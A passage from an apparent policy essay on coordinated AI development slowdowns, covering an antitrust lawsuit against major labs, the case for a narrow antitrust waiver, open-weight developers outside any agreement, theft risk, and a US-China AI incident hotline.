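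Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), they allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Publicly supporting the same policy is very different from making a secret deal, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations that pacing requires. It may help that Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something labs could "individually" adopt.

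A waiver would also suit the companies that want it. Imagine four labs that each cut their spending on new models by a quarter and go on charging $20 a month. Their customers would pay the same for slower improvement, and the labs would keep the savings. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes a joint slowdown much easier to agree to, but it also makes joining one a weak signal of a company's intentions, even though joint slowdowns would do the most for safety. A lab that slows down alone sends a better signal but may achieve little.

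The companies' self-interest is a reason to write an antitrust waiver carefully, but not a sufficient reason to refuse one. The waiver could cover training limits, test results and incident reports, exclude prices and products, and require the companies to publish what they agreed. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for talks about safety tests, but an agreement to train more slowly probably needs a law, which would have the further benefit of binding companies that don't want to take part.

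### Developers outside the agreement

Zuckerberg opposes any policy that would delay American releases by even a month, and Moonshot and DeepSeek publish models that anybody can retrain. AISI found that recent open models were about four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If these developers kept up their pace, companies that agreed to a frontier freeze longer than that would lose their lead.

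Chinese labs might slow somewhat if they had less to copy, but a slowdown also makes theft more rewarding, because American labs accumulate methods they have discovered but not yet used. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole those methods, the American labs would probably abandon the slowdown at once. Labs therefore need better security to sustain a long slowdown, and OpenAI's August work on its research environments contributes to that security.

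Amodei's third step is to try to bring China into an agreement while keeping the export controls that he hopes will preserve America's lead. So far the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Anthropic applauded. The hotline could help them respond to the next break-in, but it doesn't let either country see how fast the other is training its models.
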